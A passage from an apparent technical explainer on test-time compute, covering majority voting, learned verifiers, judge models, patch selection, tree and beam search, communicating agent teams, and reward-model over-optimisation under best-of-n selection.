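Majority voting needs no test and no trained selector. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes prompting the model to reason step by step, sampling several lines of reasoning, and returning the most common final answer. Only the final answers count in the vote, not the reasoning. On the train question, A and B both give 2 hours 25 minutes, so together they get half the votes on average, against 30% for D and 20% for C. With enough candidates, this vote is almost always right.

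The method requires answers that a program can match, so it suits numbers better than essays or code. It also fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, for example when a question has a trap and the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| Candidates | At least one is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
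| 11 | 99.6% | 25% |
| 51 | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

As the number of candidates grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability the model assigns to it. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, the vote becomes increasingly certain to pick it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use this to identify the limit of voting accuracy over a whole benchmark, which is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

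The right answer can win a vote without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. Bay and Yearick analysed published samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, with 256 candidates for each of 500 MATH problems. At least one candidate was correct on 88% of the problems. Voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 candidates, compared with 27% for a single sample. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in over half of the problems that voting got right, the right answer was the most common one but didn't have a majority.

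### Learned verifiers

A learned verifier scores each candidate by its estimated chance of being correct. Unlike a vote, it can in principle pick out a correct answer that appears only once. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method, along with the GSM8K benchmark of 8,500 problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021).

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on about 7,500 training problems with written solutions. It sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the generator, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the marks. For each test problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

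The generator trained for only two passes over the data. With longer training, the accuracy of a single answer kept improving, but coverage with 100 samples fell because the model became overconfident and its solutions varied less. A generator that gives the best single answers can therefore be worse for selection.

A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to using a model about 30 times as large. But the smaller model used over three times as much computation per question to generate its answers, measured as parameters times samples and not including scoring.

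The marks were imperfect, since a solution with faulty reasoning could still reach the right number. On small training sets the verifier didn't help, and OpenAI suggests that it memorised the final answers instead of learning to recognise good reasoning. A small verifier with a large generator did much better than the reverse, which the researchers took as a sign that verifiers often rely on rough cues. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 400, then began to fall. With 100 candidates, letting the three to five highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer improved the results further.

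Brown and colleagues later tested selectors on much larger sets of candidates, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. They compared a plain vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the selector that improved most went only from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy. The share of covered problems it answered correctly fell from 49% to 42%. Correct solutions to the newly covered problems were extremely rare, and a vote cannot find such solutions. The result is weaker evidence about learned verifiers in general, because the reward model was a general-purpose one.

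Later verifiers use more computation or more information. *Generative Verifiers* describes verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These raised best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) considers all the candidates together when it scores each one, and improved best-of-64 accuracy on hard mathematics by up to 6% over other verifiers.

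### Judge models that compare candidates

A judge model is a language model that reads the candidates and picks the best, usually without special training. In *GenSelect* (2025), the prompt contains the problem and a numbered list of solutions, and the judge reasons about them and returns the number of the best one. Including the full reasoning of long solutions takes up a lot of the prompt, and early experiments found no significant benefit over including a summary.

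Comparing solutions is hard for small models, so Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B, to choose among them. For problems that the model solved less than half the time, they built lists of up to 16 of its solutions, of which at least one and at most half were correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing a correct solution. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of mathematics contest problems and one coding benchmark, with eight candidates per problem from the original Qwen3-1.7B.

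| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| 1.7B judge, untrained | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| 1.7B judge, trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| 8B judge, untrained | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Perfect selector (pass@8) | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

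On the mathematics problems, training brought the small judge close to the performance of an untrained judge nearly five times its size. The trained judge's lead over the majority vote on the two AIME contests was under two points, less than the variation between runs. On the HMMT problems, it added 11 points, while voting added nothing. Even there, it chose correctly on only about two-thirds of the problems that had a correct candidate.

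The gains on code were smaller. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the cause is the unit tests that supplied the training labels, which can pass a faulty program or fail a good one. The mathematics judge also helped when the candidates came from stronger models. With solutions from Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 69.2% to 78.3%, slightly above the 76.7% from voting.

Judges can also score candidates one at a time, but whole-number scores often tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gets finer scores by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that gives a 60% chance to 4 and a 40% chance to 5 produces a score of 4.4, while one that gives them 90% and 10% produces 4.1, though both would have written "4". Systems using this method reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified,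 a set of 500 software bugs. Those results depend on the quality of the candidates as well as on the selector.

Finer scores can still be too close together to trust. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines this method's scores on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with five attempts that included both successes and failures. The median gap between scores was 0.049, and in 14 tasks it was below 0.02.

Scoring each candidate many times and averaging reduces random error. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured what remains. For a pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, let $q$ be the chance that the judge ranks the incorrect one at least as high. They split this into two parts:

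$$q = q^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If a judge usually scores the correct candidate higher, averaging more scores brings $q$ and both parts towards zero. If the judge consistently prefers the wrong candidate, averaging brings $q$ towards one, and the variance still falls towards zero, but only because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

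In one study, two open models judged their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, with 128 candidates per problem. The best method scored random groups of four candidates together, reshuffled the groups and averaged the results. As judging used more computation, the variance kept falling but the bias levelled off. Accuracy stopped rising an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128. In a smaller test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1, accuracy when selecting from eight candidates stopped rising about 9 points below pass@8.

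A better selector could also improve results from newer models. Buvanesh and colleagues cite Terminal-Bench 4 results in which pass@5 is higher than pass@1 by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. In a preliminary experiment, using other models as judges reduced the bias for one of the two open models, so part of the problem may be that a model tends to accept its own mistakes as correct.

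### Choosing among code patches

Software fixes are hard to choose by voting, because two correct patches rarely have the same text. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected the patches that six coding agents submitted for the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The best agent fixed 396 bugs, and 443 were fixed by at least one of the six. The candidates came from different systems, so their errors may vary more than those of repeated samples from one reference model.

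PatchFusion chooses among candidate patches without using tests or a language model. It first merges identical patches and counts them. It then groups patches that change related files and use similar identifiers, and picks a representative from the group with the most support. Finally, it may rebuild that patch from small edits that appear in more than one candidate. The decision takes about 3 milliseconds per bug once the patches are loaded and processed.

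| Selector | Bugs fixed, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Most frequent identical patch | 384 |
| Random choice | 388 |
| Most frequent identical patch that passes regression tests | 392 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | 396 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 403 |
| PatchFusion | 426 |
| Perfect selector | 443 |

Random choice fixed 388 bugs, so the selectors differed on only 55. PatchFusion gained 38 of those and the judge model gained 8. The regression tests added little because they check that existing features still work, and a patch can pass them without fixing the bug.

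PatchFusion can also fix a bug when every candidate patch fails, which even a perfect selector could not do. One bug in the web framework Django required two edits, so that one function returned a new value and another passed it on. Three candidates contained the first edit and three contained the second, but no candidate fixed the bug. PatchFusion combined the two edits into a patch that worked.

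When DeepSeek-V4-Pro combined the candidates by writing its own patch, it fixed 317 bugs, 79 fewer than when it chose one. In 96 cases the new patch could not be applied to the code. On 92 bugs that some candidate had already fixed, the new patch failed. Buvanesh and colleagues saw a related problem when a model repeatedly merged its own solutions to coding problems. Starting with 128 candidates instead of 8 lowered the final accuracy by 6 points. Keeping only the better-scoring half after each round reversed the decline.

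Yang and colleagues also looked at what PatchFusion missed before its rebuilding step, on SWE-bench Verified and a second set of 300 bugs in several programming languages. For 55 bugs, the method had a correct candidate but picked a wrong one. In 42 of them, the correct patch was in the same group as the chosen one, so the method had found the right part of the code but picked the wrong version of the fix. The correct patch was often less similar to the other candidates than the wrong one was, and in 16 cases the wrong patch scored higher overall on the measures of agreement. The researchers suggest that the next useful signal would be whether each edit is necessary.

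## Branching: selecting before the output is finished

Best-of-n generates every candidate in full, including those that go wrong early. If a ten-step solution contains a fatal mistake in its second step, the tokens for the remaining eight are wasted. Branching reduces this waste by scoring unfinished outputs, dropping the weak ones and using the saved tokens to continue the better ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats branching as a separate family of methods from both choosing among finished candidates and extending a single line of reasoning.

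### Scores for unfinished solutions

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. In *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, the outcome model outputs yes or no for whether the final answer is correct, and the process model labels every step before outputting its verdict.

The step labels can come from people, but Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had little success with a public set of human labels. Even best-of-n easily exploited the resulting PRM's mistakes, probably because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and the team was using Google's PaLM 2. They instead had PaLM 2 complete the solution many times from each step, and labelled the step with the fraction of completions that reached the right answer. If three of eight completions succeed, the label is 0.375.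 This estimates the chance of finishing correctly from that point, which is what a search needs. A step with a high label may still be wrong, since the model can recover from a mistake.

### Three ways to branch

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. The version that Snell and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Sample N candidates for the first step.
2. Score them with the PRM and keep the best N/M.
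3. Continue each survivor in M ways, which gives N candidates again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, then choose among them.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four partial solutions after each round. A variant called lookahead search writes up to k further steps before scoring each candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but it takes about k + 1 times as much compute.

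Beam search never returns to a path it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search can, because it keeps the whole tree and updates its opinion of earlier steps. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe this loop:

1. Starting from the prompt, follow promising steps down to the edge of the explored tree.
2. Sample new steps there.
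3. Complete the solution from a new step and score the result.
4. Update the average score of every step on the path back to the prompt.

The averages in the last item are the backed-up values. A common rule for the first item picks the continuation with the highest value of

$$\bar{s} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is its average score, $v$ its number of visits, $V$ the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ a constant that rewards exploration. Suppose $c$ is 0.5, one continuation averages 0.6 over eight visits and another averages 0.5 over two. The rule gives them 0.87 and 1.04, so the search tries the less explored one next.

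Speculative rejection only prunes. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, noticed that best-of-n leaves much of a graphics processor's memory idle at first, because short outputs take up little room. Their method fills that space with extra candidates:

1. Start far more candidates than the processor could finish.
2. When memory is nearly full, score the partial outputs with an ordinary reward model.
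3. Stop a fixed share of them, such as the worst half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat as memory fills again, then return the finished output with the highest score.

In one example with 1,000 candidates, stopping the weak ones after 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the eventual winner, though that figure assumes a cutoff chosen with hindsight. In the full tests, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on a single processor at similar speed. Software may explain part of the difference, because the team wrote an efficient system for its own method but ran best-of-n with a standard library function. The gain was smaller for a model already trained to follow instructions, because its shorter answers left fewer chances to stop weak candidates early.

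### One small tree

Suppose a problem takes three steps of 100 tokens each. The model gets each step right half the time, and no later step can repair a wrong one, so a single solution is right one time in eight. A program can check finished solutions exactly but must rely on a scorer for unfinished ones.

With 1,200 tokens, the program can generate either four complete solutions or four candidate steps at each of the three stages. In the second case, it can keep the best partial solution and continue it in four ways, or keep the best two and continue each in two ways. The table gives the chance of ending with a correct solution if the scorer misjudges each partial solution independently with the probability shown.

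| Procedure, 1,200 tokens | Scorer never wrong | Wrong 30% of the time | Wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Branching, keep two | 72% | 50% | 41% |
| Branching, keep one | 82% | 43% | 32% |

With a perfect scorer, keeping one path does best, and best-of-n would need about 13 candidates, or 3,900 tokens, to match it. Branching does better because once the program has a correct first step, all four second steps can start from it. But when the program keeps only one path, one bad judgement ruins everything that follows, so with a less reliable scorer it is better to keep two. At a 40% error rate, branching has no advantage over best-of-n.

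The budget leaves out the scorer's work. If the scorer rereads each partial solution from the beginning, it reads another 1,200 tokens.

### Where branching breaks

Partial solutions are harder to judge than finished ones. Cinquin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching PRM on 23 mathematics benchmarks. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-eight averaged 72.7% accuracy, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, and the tree methods generated considerably more tokens. At least one of eight ordinary samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the model sometimes produced a correct solution that the PRM did not rank first.

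Early cuts can also remove every path to a correct answer. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) measured this in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. Keeping only the top-scoring candidate would have removed all the correct paths in 46% of cases at the earliest recorded stage and in 20% at the last. Keeping four candidates at the last stage would have reduced this to 6%.

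The paper also reports that the surviving branches became similar. Eight guided candidates contained 1.75 different answers on average, compared with 4.31 for eight independent samples. At least one guided candidate was correct on 67% of problems, compared with 81% for the independent samples, so even a perfect final choice could not have closed that gap.

A wider search is also more likely to select an overrated candidate, because the highest of many noisy scores is often inflated by chance. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove that hopeless partial solutions become more likely to get these inflated top scores as reasoning gets deeper. Their method chooses partial solutions that remain good choices under plausible scoring errors, and it improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average. Adding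 beams may not be a practical solution, since *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs problems where beam search fails unless the number of beams grows exponentially with output length.

Particle methods try to preserve variety by resampling partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, instead of always keeping the top few. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compares one such method with beam search. It also distinguishes between scoring a partial solution by the quality of its steps so far and scoring it by a prediction of how it will end. These scores can disagree when every step so far is correct but the approach is unlikely to reach a solution.

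Some tests have favoured branching. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found Monte Carlo tree search most accurate when computing power was plentiful and best-of-n better when it was scarce. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), picking the best of eight candidates at each step was slightly more accurate than picking the best of eight finished solutions. But *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) tested a tree search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero on grade-school mathematics and found that its accuracy levelled off and then fell slightly as its budget grew. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) offers a reason for the mixed results. A PRM trained on one model's solutions often scores another's inaccurately, so the best search strategy depends on the PRM.

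### Search, best-of-n or revision

Snell and colleagues made the best-known early comparison of these options. The comparison used 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often their PaLM 2 model solved them.

Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets but often worse at large ones. On the two easiest levels, its accuracy fell as the budget grew. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only a step or two long, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the PRM. On the third and fourth levels, where the model rarely found a correct path unaided, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest level. Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget.

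The team also tested sequential revision, in which a model writes a new attempt after seeing its previous ones. They trained the model on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. When answering, the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the attempts. With this selection, sequential attempts narrowly outperformed the same number of independent ones. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revision and independent samples worked best on harder ones.

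Choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty performed as well as best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation needed to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem in the experiment.

Beam search has done less well in later tests on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models on mathematics contests and graduate-level science questions, and found that accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beams widened. However, their beams kept the text to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the result is weak evidence about search with a good PRM.

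Yang, Li and colleagues compared parallel sampling and revision under capped budgets in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), counting the cost of selection as well as generation. On programming tasks, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples raised the average accuracy of five low-cost models by 6.2 percentage points. On mathematics, having each model choose among three of its own answers added 4.0 points. Revision, which only two of the models could run, made little difference on either type of task. A stronger model was sometimes better value. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three answers and a judging step solved 52 of 60 mathematics problems at $0.176 each, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 at $0.103 with one answer.

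### Branching with agents

An agent's actions change files, accounts or web pages, so going back to an earlier step means restoring the agent's environment as well as its text. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a fast way to copy and restore sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run. Best-of-n needs n copies of the starting environment, while tree search has to restore environments from the middle of a task.

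Choosing an action before carrying it out avoids the copying. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose four or eight actions at each turn. A second model chose one, and only that action ran. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four proposals and 55.2% with eight. The larger K2-Horizon-375B rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four, but only to 76.7% with eight. Both agents needed 40–50% fewer turns, partly because the selector rejected repeats of commands that had already failed.

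The method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens. Both selector models solve over 80% of these tasks on their own, so a developer with access to one of them might do better using that model to solve the tasks directly. Bhandari and colleagues describe the method as more of a thought experiment than a practical approach.

Letting one agent work for longer has also had mixed results. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), most of the five models improved at first when allowed to work longer, then levelled off or got worse, sometimes losing answers they had found with a smaller budget. Yang, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its own progress every two turns, and its score on tasks in simulated apps fell from 78 to 55 out of 160. Drafting several plans and carrying out one also lowered the average score on those tasks, but some models often failed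 to return a usable plan, so the test provides little evidence about choosing among good plans.

### Agents that share partial results

Independent agents cannot use each other's discoveries until they finish. To let agents share discoveries while they worked, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents the same task and a shared directory for findings, failures and scores, with no manager or assigned roles. Each agent had to start with a different approach and could adopt another's only after seeing a clearly better result.

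Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games in which players must work out the rules and goals for themselves. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the agents completed all levels of a game, averaged over 25 games.

| Team size | Communicating team | Best of as many independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
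| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

A team therefore did as well as roughly four to seven times as many independent agents. The gain came from a few games, since teams of five only ever completed four of them. On one of these, LP85, teams succeeded in 65% of trials, while a single agent failed in all 64 of its trials. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra complete these games easily, so the result is about tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

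The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. But independent agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three to match its success rate, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better, because coordination took effort before it improved results. On two games, a team of five that split one agent's normal allowance of actions did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance.

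Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. One agent needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while another needs four hours and then two. Working separately, each takes six hours. If they share the first breakthrough, and the second agent can still do the next stage in two hours, they finish in three. In general, the best independent agent takes the minimum of the agents' total times, while a team takes the sum of the minimum times at each stage:

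$$T_{\text{best}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij},$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the time agent $i$ needs for stage $j$. The team's time can never be longer in this model, but the model assumes that agents can recognise real progress and keep searching in different directions after sharing it.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 often lacks a reliable measure of progress, because the official tests run only at the end. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of its tasks, compared with 52.5% for one agent. At least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. That last figure assumes that the better result is always chosen, and there were only two team trials, so the small difference between 60.7% and 62.4% doesn't show that communication did harm.

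Communication also helped on longer tasks where agents could check a numerical score as they worked. On a shape-packing problem, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 in three hours, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents. In a contest to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits, a team of four trailed for the first hour but reached 1,957 bytes after four days. The best of the independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes.

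Best-of-n can also select among whole teams. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave Qwen3.8-27B agents 12 long tasks with automatic scoring. The best of ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten tasks. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one. If the scores of teams of size $k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, a budget of $B$ agents gives an expected best score of about

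$$\mu_k + \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}.$$

Teamwork raises the mean, and choosing among several teams adds a gain that grows slowly with the number of teams. A single large team doesn't get this gain, because there is nothing to choose among. The formula correctly predicted whether small teams would beat independent agents on nine of the 12 tasks.

### Forking a conversation or a draft

People branch when they return to an earlier point in a conversation or draft, try another continuation and keep whichever version they prefer. The writer who chose among twelve GPT-3 continuations every few lines was doing a kind of beam search with one beam and a human selector. Loom, an open-source writing tool, displays continuations as a tree so the writer can go back to a rejected branch.

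Chat products offer a simpler form of branching. Editing an earlier message in ChatGPT starts a new line of conversation and keeps the old one, and in September 2025 OpenAI added a command that copies a conversation up to a chosen reply into a new chat. A user can then explore two directions without either affecting the other. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code can restore the conversation and the files it has edited to an earlier checkpoint, but this doesn't undo changes made by commands it ran, such as file deletions.

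## When the selector is wrong

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and each extra candidate increases the chance that a bad output gets the highest score. Past some number of candidates, the selected outputs can get worse even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

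### How selection favours errors

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average zero over all outputs, but their average is positive among high-scoring outputs because a positive error raises the score just as higher quality does. Quality and error contribute equally on average here, so an output that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5.

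The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

With errors of this kind, selecting for a higher score still raises quality, but only half as fast as the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that expected quality always rises with the score when the errors are independent and normally distributed. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among the top-scoring outputs than elsewhere.

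Suppose a reward model ranks outputs perfectly, except that one in 1,000 contains something it greatly overrates. These outputs get the highest scores, but on average they are no better than an output drawn at random.

| Candidates | Chance of returning a flawed output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

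Quality peaks somewhere between 100 and 200 candidates. This reward model would rank random pairs of outputs correctly 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem.

With very many candidates, the result depends only on the top-ranked answer. On the train question, that is B, which is correct. The share of correct replies rises from 50% with one candidate to 59% with two, falls to 57.5% with five as the wrong answer C displaces A, and then climbs towards 100% as B is chosen more often.

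Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of how a reward model can acquire such a flaw. If longer answers are always better in its training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Selection then favours answers longer than any in that data, where the rule no longer holds. They had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

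### An experiment with a "gold" reward model

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. They treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality and labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs by marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as the better one. They used 90% of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the outputs of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

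The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty strength in earlier formulas. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

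If scores are normally distributed, the highest of $n$ scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and the KL divergence grows roughly as $\ln n$. Without errors, the gain would therefore be close to proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which is why $d$ is defined as that square root.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, true reward peaks at $d = 2$. That is a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 candidates.

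| Candidates | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-60,000 is about as good here as best-of-four, even though it requires generating 15,000 times as many candidates. But any number of candidates from about 30 to 1,000 gives at least 95% of the maximum gain, so a developer with a similar reward model could choose a number far from the ideal and lose little.

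The team chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions remained accurate in tests with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell only after more selection. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's.

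Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, and moved much further from the reference model for the same gain. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on gold scores as stopping training early.

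The experiment leaves out one source of error, the gap between what annotators choose and what people really want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. The general shape of the curve is better established than the number of candidates at which a real system would peak.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

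Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one by modelling outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that no selection method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pm)\}},$$

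where $K$ is the KL divergence, $m$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits the gain by how far the method moves from the reference model, and the second by how much the data can reveal. Once $K$ passes the second term, further selection cannot raise the limit.

Extra data raises that limit slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. The model is deliberately crude because it assumes that a comparison provides information only about the two outputs in it, while a real reward model generalises to new ones.

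To test the prediction, the team repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 test prompts. They measured the peak gain for each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln m}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{m}$ and 57% for $m$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't establish the exact form. For the two larger proxies, the square root of the logarithm fitted better. The pattern also held when labelling noise reversed about a third of the labels.

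### Whether best-of-n is the right rule for an imperfect selector

If the reward model is imperfect, some other way of using its scores might do better than taking the highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that one does, at least when the aim is a high average true reward. They measure the reward model's error by the average squared gap between its score and the true reward, over outputs drawn from the reference model:

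$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y) - r(y))^2\right].$$

They then ask how far best-of-n falls short of some better model $\pi^*$. The answer depends on how well the reference model covers that model's outputs, which they measure by $C$, the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over outputs of $\pi^*$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

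$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term shrinks as n grows, because good outputs are more likely to be among the candidates. The second term is the loss from over-optimisation. Best-of-n multiplies each output's probability by at most n. These multipliers average 1 over the reference model, so their average square is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on returned outputs is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$.

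The best choice of n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of about $C^{1/3}\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For every n, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which best-of-n falls short by about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. No method could guarantee a shortfall smaller than about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With ε at 0.001 and $C$ near 1, the shortfall is about 0.01 for best-of-n and about 0.001 for the best possible guarantee.

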